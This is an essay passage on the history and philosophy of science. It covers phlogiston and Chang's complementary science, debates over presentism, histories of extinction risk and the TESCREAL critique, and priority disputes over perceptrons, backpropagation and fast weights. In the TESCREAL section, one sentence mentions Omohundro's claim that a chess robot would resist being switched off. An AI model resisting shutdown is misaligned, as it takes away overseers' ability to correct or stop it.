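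Some never gave up phlogiston. Priestley was still defending it from exile in America in 1796. The Swiss-born Jean-André De Luc objected to the new chemistry because he believed that rain forms when air turns into water. In Paris, Jean-Claude Delamétherie, the editor of a leading physics journal, opposed Lavoisier, and Lamarck had his own chemical system. In Germany, Johann Christian Wiegleb and Johann Friedrich Westrumb kept to the theory although their colleagues nearly ostracised them.

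Others looked for a compromise or declined to choose. Friedrich Gren, Jeremias Richter and Johan Gadolin accepted oxygen but kept phlogiston too. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought nobody knew enough to decide, and he resented the new French chemical names because using them meant taking a side. Chang put Cavendish in this group, and also Berthollet, who never accepted Lavoisier's theory of acids.

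Chang's most original evidence concerns younger chemists who learned Lavoisier's system and then attacked it. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel not to use the word "caloric", because all his friends thought that the French system "already totters on its base". That same year two experimenters in London passed an electric current through water and were puzzled that hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, almost two inches away. If the current was breaking up particles of water, both gases should have appeared in the same place. The German Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water was an element after all, which became hydrogen by joining with negative electricity and oxygen by joining with positive electricity. This is nearly Cavendish's theory, with "negative electricity" in place of "phlogiston".

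Humphry Davy was about ten when Lavoisier's textbook came out. He later showed that muriatic acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. He also rejected caloric and for a time considered bringing phlogiston back. Frank James of the Royal Institution told Chemistry World that the idea of this younger group of dissenters was "pretty new".

Most of the younger critics had no wish to revive phlogiston, and Chang did not claim that it had nearly won. He admitted that Lavoisier's chemistry dominated the textbooks. He attributed this success partly to Lavoisier's well-organised campaign, but mainly to a slower change in how chemists thought about substances. They were coming to see substances as combinations of building blocks that they could weigh, and had less use for "principles" that gave other substances their properties. Phlogiston was one such principle. Chang noted that oxygen as the source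 of acidity and caloric as the source of fluidity were also principles, and chemists later dropped those ideas too.

### Kuhn loss and complementary science

When scientists replace one framework with another, they may lose some of the old one's explanations, results or even questions. Historians and philosophers call this Kuhn loss, after Thomas Kuhn. The phlogiston chemists explained why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers regarded each metal as a separate element and stopped asking why metals are alike.

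Chang proposed that historians and philosophers should try to recover such losses, and called this work complementary science. It also includes questioning what scientists take for granted and following up old experiments with new ones. Chang argued that scientists can't do all of this themselves, because specialists have to treat some things as settled in order to study others. He has confirmed old reports that water boils at unusual temperatures under standard conditions. While reproducing early electrical experiments, he found that a gold wire dissolves in salt water when it carries a current at roughly 2 to 3.5 volts. Priestley had reported in 1802 dissolving a gold wire in plain water with a battery.

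These are results about nature, and other people can check them in a laboratory. Chang admits that old theories are harder to recover in this way. Kuhn thought that a new framework marks progress if it solves more problems than the old one did. Chang asks how anyone can know this, since the new framework may look better only because scientists stopped working on the old one.

Chang also concludes that scientists should keep several systems of practice going within a field, a view he calls pluralism, and that historians should say whether past scientists chose well. In a passage that Gordin quotes, Chang wrote that such judgements do nothing to the dead and that "we have a duty to ourselves" to make them. He judged that the phlogiston chemists had been more willing to adapt their theories to new phenomena, while Lavoisier's side had been dogmatic.

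Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objected that this verdict repeats what the phlogiston chemists said about their opponents. Chang contrasted amateurs using cheap equipment with Lavoisier and his costly, state-supported experiments. But Lavoisier paid for most of his instruments himself, while Priestley had money from an earl and a laboratory worth £600, and Cavendish was extremely rich. Lavoisier's allies also disagreed with him in public, which makes it hard to see them as a dogmatic party. A historian who wants to judge past scientists has to check the losing side's claims at least as carefully as the winning side's.

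### Gordin on the cost of a detour

Gordin objected that Chang still needs a standard for deciding which abandoned ideas deserved better, and that this standard is present-day science. The claim that phlogiston might have led chemists to the electron sooner counts in phlogiston's favour only because physicists now believe in electrons. Gordin did not accuse Chang of ordinary Whig history. Butterfield's complaints mostly don't apply to Chang, who states his assumptions openly and sympathises with the losing side.

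Gordin also argued that work on phlogiston would have taken time and money away from the research that followed Lavoisier's victory. He suggested that the concept of entropy might have come later, or that nobody would have developed spectral analysis, which identifies substances by the light they give off. Nobody can know, and anyone who tries to work it out has to rely on today's science again.

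He preferred what he jokingly called Tory history, the effort to see the past as people saw it then. This is difficult and nobody fully succeeds, but it teaches students to see the world from someone else's point of view. He thought that abandoning it would be a Kuhn loss for historians, and concluded that historians must choose between Tory history and complementary science.

Chang replied that the present-day standpoint he judges from differs from that of orthodox scientists. He can't reject all of modern science, and neither can Gordin, but he can do without a good deal of it. This reply works for the experiments on boiling water, where Chang doubted the textbook account and then checked it. It works less well for the electron, where he takes present physics for granted and uses it to show that phlogiston had promise. It also doesn't answer the question about cost.

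*Lost in Innovation*, a LessWrong post that draws on Chang's book, claims that by discarding phlogiston, Lavoisier's followers delayed the understanding of energy and electrons in chemistry "by decades". Supporting a number like that would require estimating how fast phlogiston research would have advanced and what it would have displaced, which the post doesn't consider.

Gordin's demand for a choice seems too strong, however. To see how well Cavendish's theory worked, Chang first had to learn to think in its terms, which is what Gordin wants historians to do. The same person can then ask whether the theory was any good.

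### Kusch on the evidence and the reasons

Kusch went through Chang's list of dissenters and found it weak. Torbern Bergman and Pierre-Joseph Macquer died in 1784 and Carl Wilhelm Scheele in 1786, so none of them could have resisted Lavoisier's textbook of 1789. Berthollet helped to write the new chemical nomenclature and the French reply to Kirwan, so he was clearly on Lavoisier's side. Gadolin published a textbook of Lavoisier's chemistry in 1798. Davy's interest in phlogiston may have been partly due to the war with France, and he dropped it when the war ended.

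A list of names is also hard to interpret without a total. Kusch cited Carleton Perrin's count for France, where 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 declared their support in the 1790s. The remaining six of the 75 authors, or 8 per cent, continued to resist.

Perrin's numbers show that the conversion in France was nearly complete, but France was where Lavoisier's influence was greatest. In Germany and Sweden the dispute came five to ten years later. Kusch set aside the German and Swedish chemists because they were not among the small group whose arguments could decide the matter in the 1780s. That may be right for working out who settled the dispute, but not for working out how many chemists were still unconvinced. Chang's evidence shows that Lavoisier still had serious critics around 1800, but as Kusch pointed out, they did not necessarily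 support phlogiston.

Kusch also denied that there was one phlogiston system to preserve. *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain* (Stewart 2012) describes how chemists' accounts of phlogiston differed. French chemists had linked it with sulphur. The Scottish professor William Cullen taught in the 1760s that it was a compound of an acid and a noxious air. Kirwan identified it with inflammable air, while Cavendish came to think that inflammable air was phlogiston joined to water. Cavendish used Kirwan's failure to get inflammable air out of fixed air as an argument against Kirwan's whole theory, and Lavoisier borrowed the argument.

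Kusch argued mainly that even if the experiments could not decide between the theories, chemists had good reasons to believe one side, because they could judge whom to trust. His example, from the historian Karl Hufbauer, is a quarrel in Germany over the red calx of mercury. Lavoisier had reported that it gives off oxygen when heated. In 1790 and 1791 several German defenders of phlogiston said that fresh calx gives off none, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. When chemists in Berlin got oxygen every time, the defenders replied that it came from the water, and that a competent chemist would drive the water out first. They then took any oxygen that still appeared as proof that the drying had gone wrong.

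Sociologists call this an experimenters' regress. The two sides could not agree on the result until they agreed on who had done the experiment properly, and they judged that by the result. Sigismund Hermbstädt broke the deadlock in 1793. He used some calx that his opponents had sent him and offered them some of his own. He heated their calx in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including their students, and showed that the gas weighed as much as the calx had lost. His opponents' resistance collapsed within months.

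Cavendish would also have expected the gas, so the result did not refute him. In his theory, a calx heated by itself takes phlogiston back from the water inside it and becomes metal, and water that has lost phlogiston is dephlogisticated air. Hermbstädt showed that Lavoisier, unlike his German critics, had reported the experiment correctly. That was a good reason to trust Lavoisier's reports of experiments, but a poor reason to believe in caloric.

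Kusch thought this undermined Chang's pluralism, since most chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to follow Lavoisier. But even if it was reasonable for nearly every chemist to join the more trustworthy side, chemistry as a whole might still have benefited from a few continuing with the other. Chang needs only this weaker claim, though he would have to show that those few could have achieved something.

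### When is an idea abandoned too soon?

If scientists abandoned an idea too soon, they would have done better to keep it, and listing the idea's merits is not enough to show that. A historian first has to name a version of the idea that somebody held. The version of phlogiston most like electrons was a weightless fluid connected with electricity. Kirwan's phlogiston was a gas he could collect and weigh, and Cavendish's explained water. Chang can't credit "the phlogiston theory" with both one version's resemblance to electrons and another's experimental success.

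The historian must also show that people stopped working on the idea, and here Chang's own evidence complicates his case. If phlogiston still had capable supporters around 1800, and Davy could take it up again after that, then chemists had longer to develop it than the usual story allows, and it did not lead them to the electron. Chang could answer that a few scattered chemists cannot do as much as a whole profession, which is true, but then the slow conversion matters less to his argument.

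Only evidence from the time can show whether the decision was unreasonable, which is a separate question from whether it turned out to be harmful. Cavendish's remark of 1784 is good evidence that a well-informed chemist could still prefer phlogiston then, and Hermbstädt's experiment is evidence that doing so had become harder by 1793.

To show that abandoning phlogiston set science back, a historian needs a believable route from the old idea to the later discovery, using people and equipment that existed at the time. Chang notes that many writers had suspected a link between phlogiston and electricity. But they disagreed about what either one was, and the leading expert on the subject, Martinus van Marum, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's chemistry suited his electrical research better. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897 with vacuum tubes that nobody could have made in van Marum's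 time. The historian must also show that the gain would have been worth more than whatever the same people would otherwise have done. If only a few chemists had persisted, they would have given up little other work, but they would also have been less likely to succeed.

On this evidence, chemists lost some good questions when they gave up phlogiston, but nobody has shown that they gave it up too soon. It is easier to argue that an idea was abandoned too soon when someone revives it and it works, as happened with neural networks after years out of favour and with some early AI-safety proposals. Even then, the revival may have succeeded because of something that was missing the first time, such as faster computers, in which case people may have been right to give the idea up.

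## Histories written to serve present causes

Chang openly writes history as an activist for neglected science. This is a form of strategic presentism, in which historians openly choose and frame part of the past because it bears on a present problem. Critics fear that such historians will find whatever their cause needs. Two recent works connected with AI risk raise the same worry. One presents concern about human extinction as an intellectual achievement, and the other traces the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to eugenics.

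### What Hunt opposed

Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution, wrote the column *Against Presentism* (2002) as president of the American Historical Association. She complained that historians and students were deserting the distant past for the twentieth century and interpreting the past in terms of present concerns. She thought the second habit encouraged moral complacency, because people in the past always fail to meet our standards. Her examples were that the Greeks kept slaves, David Hume was a racist, and European women supported imperial ventures.

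Hunt considered such findings relevant but objected to the feeling of superiority that came with them. She described how her students got over it when they read Hegel's lectures on history. They first seized on his racist remarks about Africa. Then they noticed that their condescension towards Hegel came from his own belief that later generations are better placed to see the truth, which meant that their successors would have the same advantage over them.

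Hunt was more accepting of present concerns in history than her column's title suggests. She credited them with reviving the study of imperialism, and said that new concerns invariably reveal forgotten parts of the past. She accepted that historians could take questions from the present, but she didn't want them to study only their own roots or to judge everyone else's life by modern standards.

### Foucault's history of the present

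The older of strategic presentism's two sources is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who called *Discipline and Punish*, his 1975 book on the prison, a "history of the present". According to Kornbluh and Morgan's *Introduction* to a 2016 collection of essays on presentism, that present was above all the prison riots of the early 1970s.

Foucault began with a practice that people took for granted, locking up criminals, and went back to a time when it was not the normal punishment. *Discipline and Punish* opens with the public torture and execution of a man who had attacked Louis XV in 1757, then gives the timetable of a house for young prisoners from about eighty years later. Foucault accounted for the change by following techniques of drill, inspection and timekeeping through barracks, schools and workshops, instead of accepting the usual explanation that people had become more humane.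 By the end, the prison looks like an institution that people created for particular reasons and that might never have existed.

Foucault denied that he was writing "a history of the past in terms of the present". His question came from the 1970s, but he didn't assume that people in 1757 had modern ideas or that punishment had improved since. Unlike a Whig historian, he wanted to make the present look less inevitable. This kind of history, which he called genealogy, can't by itself show that a practice is wrong, because a practice that began for bad reasons may have good ones now.

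In *The upside of presentism* (2008), the education scholar Lynn Fendler drew on Foucault to defend a "strategic" use of presentism. She contrasted it with what she called rationalistic history, which extends a line from the past into the future and casts the historian as a prophet. Her example was a textbook on American schooling that ended by telling schools to prepare people for the job market. A strategic presentist deliberately looks at the past from a present point of view to expose the assumptions behind that view. Fendler therefore allowed historians to use present ideas if they also questioned them, but not to use history to confirm them. She said less about what a historian should do when an assumption survives the questioning.

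### Oreskes on motives and methods

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who began as a geologist, asked in *Why I Am a Presentist* (2013) whether historians could do something similar to geologists, who infer past events from processes they can watch today. She rejected substantive presentism, the belief that the past was much like the present, and methodological presentism, which would have historians study the Arab Spring to understand the French Revolution. She thought historians should start by assuming that the past was different.

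She defended only what she called motivational presentism, which means choosing subjects because they matter now. She thought every historian did this anyway. American universities teach many courses on the American Civil War and few on the English one, though nobody supposes the American war was more important in itself. Historians who deny having such motives lose their best argument for public funding and leave questions about expertise and evidence to journalists.

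Oreskes admitted that motives may "spill over" into methods, but said that historians can deal with this to some extent by being aware of it. That answer is rather weak, since people often act on biases they know they have. Her own research provides a better one. She and Erik Conway were worried about climate change, so they studied campaigns to cast doubt on science. They relied on a large collection of tobacco-industry documents, which the statistician Stanton Glantz had worked to make available because he wanted to reduce smoking. The records showed, for example, that the physicist Frederick Seitz, who later disputed the evidence on global warming, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, and anyone can check this whether or not they care about the climate.

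Worry about the climate was a motive for Oreskes and Conway to ask whether the people who disputed climate science had also defended tobacco. It would have determined their conclusion if they had decided in advance that all of these people were paid by industry. When they found no record of a payment, they could have said it was well hidden, and no document could have counted against them. One way to tell whether a concern motivated a history or determined its conclusion is to ask what the historian could have found in the archive that would have changed the answer.

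### Spivak and the Victorianists

In March 2015 a group of scholars of Victorian literature called the V21 Collective published a manifesto of ten theses. In the first, quoted in Lobdell's *The Value of Things after the V21 Manifesto*, they accused their field of doing "little more than exhaustively describe, preserve, and display the past". Kornbluh and Morgan, who led the group, suggested treating presentism as a strategy instead of a mistake. They still saw the nineteenth century around them, in financial speculation, inequality and coal, and joked that no novelist had captured the crash of 2008 better than Anthony Trollope, in a book from 1875.

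David Sweeney Coombs and Danielle Coriale introduced a journal forum on "strategic presentism". They wanted scholars to "think critically about the past in the present in order to change the present", a phrase that Travis Chi Wing Lau quotes with approval in *"Strategic Presentism" and 18th-Century Studies* (2018). This goes further than Oreskes, who wanted historians to join public debates but did not ask them to advocate particular positions.

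The name "strategic presentism" adapts "strategic essentialism", a term from the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, as Dimock (2018) explains in *Historicism, Presentism, Futurism*. In the 1980s Spivak discussed a group of historians of colonial India who wrote as if peasants had shared a single consciousness. She didn't believe they had, but she defended the idea as a strategic use of essentialism "in a scrupulously visible political interest". Members of a minority might likewise set aside the differences among themselves for a time to act together. By analogy, strategic presentists set aside some differences between periods, knowing that these are real and telling readers why they do it.

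The analogy is imperfect because people who act as if they were united may become more united, but treating the Victorians as if they were like us can't make them more like us. Spivak later gave up the term because nationalist movements had adopted it, and Dimock reports that another scholar, Nathan Hensley, wanted to abandon strategic presentism for similar reasons. People may forget that the simplification was temporary, and a historical comparison made for a lecture can then appear as fact in someone else's book.

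Some sympathetic scholars thought the group had underrated the archives. At a 2018 conference panel on strategic presentism, Abigail Droge said that old magazines could help present-day activists. Her example was the *Penny Magazine*, which in the 1830s offered useful knowledge to poor readers who had just gained the vote. Cynthia Nazarian argued that the sixteenth century is a good vantage point for commenting on public issues because it is so remote.

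Laura Martin made the best case for keeping that distance in *Dialectical Presentism* (2018), an essay about teaching the history of slavery. She described a student who had waited all term to read the 1789 autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man, but was disappointed and found him too accommodating. Martin thought readers react this way because they expect Equiano to belong to a Black community that exists today. She added that race was not yet a settled category in the early eighteenth century. Someone who reads the modern category into eighteenth-century texts will miss the evidence that people created it, and anyone who hopes to undo it needs that evidence.

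### Sweet's column and Armitage's defence

In August 2022 another president of the American Historical Association, James Sweet, a historian of Africa and the African diaspora, returned to Hunt's theme in *Is History History?* One of his examples was a tour he had taken of Elmina Castle in Ghana, where European traders held captives before shipping them across the Atlantic. The tour was designed for African Americans, although most of the captives who passed through Elmina went to Brazil and the Caribbean, and less than one per cent went to North America. He also criticised *The 1619 Project*, a New York Times history that puts slavery at the centre of the American story, and the historical arguments of conservative Supreme Court justices on guns and abortion.

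Many historians were furious. The association temporarily suspended its Twitter account, and the dispute reached Fox News and The Atlantic, according to *Hiding (from the Present) in the Past*. Two historians replied that history and politics have always been interwoven. According to Bunk's summary, another critic said that attacking younger scholars for presentism would solve none of the profession's problems. Sweet apologised within days, saying he had wanted to criticise a fault of method but had given the impression that questions arising from grief and absence matter less than those asked by the powerful.

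Sweet's apology separates the motive for asking a historical question from the accuracy of the answer, which his column had run together. African Americans have an excellent reason to ask about Elmina, but that reason doesn't change where the ships went. If the tour leaves visitors thinking that most of the captives went to North America, the tour's account is at fault. Sweet's critics were right that political motives don't disqualify a historian, but that doesn't excuse a misleading account of the slave trade.

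A year later David Armitage published an essay with the same title as Hull's, *In Defense of Presentism* (2023). He complained that historians who condemned every kind of presentism had also discarded causal explanation and the old idea of history as a teacher of life. He did not want to defend stories of inevitable progress, and he was wary of tracing the present back to its causes, because historians who select whatever connects most closely with the present may "overdetermine" their findings. He preferred motivational presentism and Loison's critical presentism, in which he included strategic presentism.

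Armitage went further than Oreskes in saying what history is for. He thought it should help people flourish by giving them the information and imagination they need to choose among possible futures. The aim is attractive, but people disagree about what flourishing is, and a historian with a firm view of it may interpret the past to support that view.

### Does it help to declare a motive?

A historian with a cause has an incentive to stop looking once they have enough evidence to support it. Readers can't tell what is missing by checking that the quotations are accurate, and the same problem arises with the badly chosen questions that Wilson and Ashplant described. Anyone can also use this method, so if historians may frame the past to serve equality, judges may frame it to serve gun rights. Calling the framing "strategy" gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

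The usual reply is that all historians have motives and that undeclared motives are worse. Readers who know a historian's purpose at least know where to look for omissions. Lau quotes the historian Eric Rauchway, who thought that writing about the past as if it did not lead to the present made history "marvelously conservative".

Disclosure can backfire, however. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of the coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they did not, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The guessers could not examine the jar properly, whereas historians can consult one another's archives. Declaring a motive is therefore most useful when critics can check the same sources and have some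 reason to do so, though it does not excuse a bad inference.

### Moynihan's discovery of extinction

The British historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan published *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* in 2020. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Moynihan has worked with existential risk researchers and openly shares their belief that preventing extinction is urgent.

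Moynihan argues that people have long imagined the end of the world but only recently the end of humanity. A religious apocalypse completes a plan and has a judge, whereas after extinction the universe carries on with nobody to find meaning in it. He thinks earlier Europeans could hardly conceive of this because they believed that nature leaves no possibility permanently unrealized. He takes this "principle of plenitude" from Arthur Lovejoy, whose history of a single idea Mayr had admired. If the principle were true, a lost species would still exist somewhere else or would one day return.

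Thomas Jefferson denied that nature had ever let a species die out, and hoped that mammoths still lived in the American interior. Denis Diderot thought humans might vanish but expected them to reappear after millions of years. In the 1790s the French anatomist Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths differed from living elephants and had died out. Within a few decades Mary Shelley had written *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that kills nearly everyone.

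The connection with present AI research is weaker. Shelley and Nick Bostrom both imagined human extinction, but Bostrom could have reached the subject through nuclear weapons and recent philosophy without reading her. Butterfield would have asked for the steps that led from one to the other. Moynihan's book can show that an idea was available, but this doesn't establish that later writers got it from earlier ones.

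The word "discovered" is also applied to both empirical findings and moral views. Cuvier discovered that species die out, and present biology supports him. The belief that human extinction would be a terrible loss is a moral view, which nobody learned from fossils. Philosophers such as Schopenhauer saw little to regret in the end of humanity, and they are likely to look like a detour in a story about people coming to see what is at stake.

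Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the existential-risk movement and is now among its harshest critics, wrote a rival history, *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres finds versions of the idea of human extinction in ancient Greece and dates the main change to the 1850s, when physicists concluded that the sun and the Earth would eventually run down. Torres also gives far more space to people who thought extinction might not be a bad thing. The two historians use many of the same texts but have different sympathies, which has at least helped to show what each might have missed.

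### The TESCREAL genealogy

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to a future in which technology transforms humanity, and longtermism holds that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily now. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI comes from this bundle, and that the bundle comes from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They state openly that they want to stop the race to build AGI.

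They can document many of the personal connections. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In the 1990s Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote for the Extropians' email list. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Butterfield asked for links of this kind, and Moynihan's account mostly lacks them.

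The link from Huxley to the Extropians is weaker. Max More, who founded that movement, set out his own transhumanism in 1990. His use of Huxley's word does not show that he adopted Huxley's eugenics, just as Descartes's description of animals as machines does not show that he had the modern concept of the reflex. Even when an idea or method does descend from eugenics, a historian still has to show what was passed on with it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to serve eugenics, and researchers now use the same methods to find racial bias in AI systems.

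Gebru and Torres think that transhumanists still rank people by intelligence and still hope to breed or build something better. Some of the best evidence for this is in recent writing, which readers can judge without knowing anything about Huxley. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures among them, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he expected technology to make the problem irrelevant. In 1996 he had sent the Extropians' mailing list a racist message about intelligence, for which he apologised when it resurfaced in 2023.

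The genealogy is weakest at explaining the ambition to build AGI. In 1965, long before the Extropians, the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Companies also have an obvious commercial reason to want such machines. A genealogy that starts from eugenics will pick out the people in AI who had transhumanist friends and overlook the many who didn't.

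James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already attacked the TESCREAL idea in 2023, when Gebru and Torres were using it in talks and articles. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said that it ignored socialist and feminist transhumanists. Hughes had helped to lead the transhumanist movement, so he had a stake in the dispute. In 2024, Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label lumps together people who disagree about important questions, including whether anybody should build AGI at all. Gebru and Torres have a partial answer, because people who fear AGI and people who want it may share friends, funders and the belief that it will decide the future. But to explain why some of them founded AI companies while others campaigned to shut such companies down, a historian has to look at what divided them.

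Moynihan's history and this one both lead to the circle around Bostrom. Much of what they document is compatible, since the same people could have learned from one tradition to fear extinction and from another to hope for enhanced humans. Neither history settles whether Omohundro was right that a chess robot would resist being switched off.

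## Who gets credit for deep learning

In the autumn of 1989 Mikel Olazaran, a doctoral student in sociology at Edinburgh, travelled around the United States asking AI researchers about the dispute over neural networks. Most of the field had considered it settled since the late 1960s, when the supporters of neural networks lost, but now their method was working. His thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), records how differently people remembered the same events once neural networks had begun to succeed. The later success of deep learning has made the arguments over credit fiercer, because people care much more about who invented a method when it works.

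### The perceptron and its official history

The quarrel was about the perceptron, a neural network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The perceptron learned to sort patterns by adjusting a single layer of weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. Both men favoured symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

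One of Minsky and Papert's examples was parity, which means telling whether an odd or even number of inputs is on. With two inputs, the machine should output yes when exactly one is on. A simple perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Each input alone must therefore pass the threshold, but then the two together will pass it too, when the output should be no. A second layer of weights solves the problem, but nobody had a reliable way to train one. They said little about networks with more layers, apart from an "intuitive judgement" that these would lead nowhere.

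*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes how this guess became part of an official history, in which the book had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argued that this version took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field and needed to justify its position. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, wrote in 1976 that much of the evidence for their approach was the absence of any specific competitor. But Stephen Grossberg and a few others were still working on neural networks at the time.

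Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had treated "a temporary handhold" as the final structure, and that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were mostly unexplored.

The official history also has the chronology wrong. Minsky and Papert's book can't have started the decline of neural networks, which began before it came out. Marvin Denicoff, who had funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before then. Another former official, Marshall Yovits, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s. Two other leading groups, both in California, had already given up neural networks. Rosenblatt carried on with a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971. Minsky and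 Papert may still have contributed to the decline, because they had been making similar criticisms for years before the book.

When neural networks came back, people retold the story of their decline with the roles reversed. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert complained that the standard version cast him in a fairy tale, and he retold it as *Snow White*, in which a jealous symbolic AI sends him and Minsky, as the huntsman, to kill her sister. In both versions, Minsky and Papert's book ended neural network research, and only the moral differs. The older version also survived, and McCain (2005) still wrote that the early research had essentially foundered when Minsky and Papert showed the perceptron's limitations.

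Olazaran refused to attribute either side's victory to its being right. He held that researchers decide what counts as technically superior during a controversy, so superiority can't explain how the controversy ends. This rule helps historians avoid triumphalism, but it leaves out a good reason for doubt at the time. Several groups had tried and failed to train networks with more than one layer in the 1960s. We now know that Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct and their guess about deeper networks was wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone in 1969 knew how to disprove the guess.

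A pattern-recognition researcher recalls on the blog 37steps that for almost 25 years people who presented work on multilayer networks were asked "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reports that by the late 1980s courses on the subject were turning students away and companies were investing millions. Many researchers then lost interest again, until a deep network won the image-recognition contest of 2012. According to *Neurons Spike Back*, the success of this "long-marginalized" approach surprised specialists, and some mocked the newcomers' ignorance of the field's theoretical concerns.

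### Backpropagation in one small network

Backpropagation, the method that made multilayer training practical, finds out how much each weight contributes to a network's error. Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is x = 2. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight w₁ and passes the result through a smooth S-shaped curve, which gives a number h. The output is y = w₂h, the right answer is t = 1, and the error is

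E = ½(y − t)²

If w₁ is 0, the curve gives h = 0.5. If w₂ is 4, the output is 2 and the error is 0.5. The procedure now works backwards, asking at each point how fast the error would change:

- For the output, the rate is y − t = 1.
- For the second weight, it is 1 × h = 0.5.
- For the hidden unit, it is 1 × w₂ = 4.
- For the first weight, it is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2, where 0.25 is the slope of the curve at this point and 2 is the input.

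This is the chain rule from calculus, by which rates of change along a chain multiply. Both weights have positive rates, so lowering either would reduce the error. If the program lowers each weight by a tenth of its rate, w₁ becomes −0.2 and w₂ becomes 3.95. The output falls to about 1.59 and the error to about 0.17.

Each step backwards reuses a number the program has already worked out. Without this reuse, a programmer could change one weight at a time and rerun the network to see the effect, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs. One backward pass finds all the rates with about as much computation as a few runs.

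Rosenblatt and his contemporaries used units that jumped abruptly from off to on. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the last calculation would have given 4 × 0 × 2 = 0, and the first weight would never have changed. Olazaran considered the switch to a smooth curve crucial to the solution.

### Linnainmaa, Werbos and the paper of 1986

The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the backward procedure in 1970 while studying rounding errors. Computers round off the result of each calculation, and he wanted to know how much each error affected the final answer. This requires the same rates of change as training a network does, with rounding errors in place of weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He described it in a master's thesis, written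 in Finnish, that had nothing to do with neural networks. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, concluded that Linnainmaa "has priority but no paternity".

Even his priority depends on how closely an earlier method has to match backpropagation. Since around 1960, engineers had used similar backward calculations in control theory, for instance to plan a rocket's path. Yann LeCun, who developed a version of backpropagation himself in 1985, wrote in 1988 that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with the discovery. The engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen suspected that nobody had yet found the earliest version.

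Paul Werbos saw the connection with neural networks. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and he recalled that Minsky called it unpromising. His thesis committee also had doubts, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting, with some remarks on neural networks. He explicitly proposed using the method for neural networks in a conference paper published in 1982. Minsky brought up the visit unprompted when he talked to Olazaran. He agreed that Werbos had had the idea but called it "certainly trivial", and said that the method learned too slowly and might get stuck before it reached a good answer.

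David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version of backpropagation in 1986. They reached it by generalising a training rule for single-layer networks that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had devised in 1960. In one experiment, their network learned the relationships in two families, one English and one Italian. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's generation or nationality, although the researchers had not specified these features. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of the mathematics, attributes the method's popularity mainly to Rumelhart's group.

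Werbos believed his idea had reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. He said that Charles Smith, an official at MIT, had rejected his proposal for a neural-network project and then moved to a foundation that helped fund Rumelhart's work. Rumelhart firmly denied any influence and said he had never heard of Werbos until after the paper came out. The link through Smith makes Werbos's account possible but doesn't prove it, and Olazaran left the matter as an allegation. Both men were speaking in 1989, when the method was already famous, and its success may have influenced their memories.

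### Fast weights and attention

The second dispute is about attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on earlier words when it processes a new one. In March 1991 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a slow network, trained in the usual way, that changes the weights of a fast network while the fast one runs. The slow network repeatedly produces two lists of numbers, now called a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value is what the network stores under it.

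To store a pair, the program multiplies every number in the value v by every number in the key k and adds the results to a table of weights, W. To read from the table, it multiplies W by another list called a query, q. In symbols:

W(new) = W(old) + v kᵀ

output = W q

Suppose the table starts empty and the program stores the value (2, 3) under the key (1, 0), then the value (6, 1) under the key (0, 1). The first pair fills the left column of W and the second fills the right:

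| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 3 | 1 |

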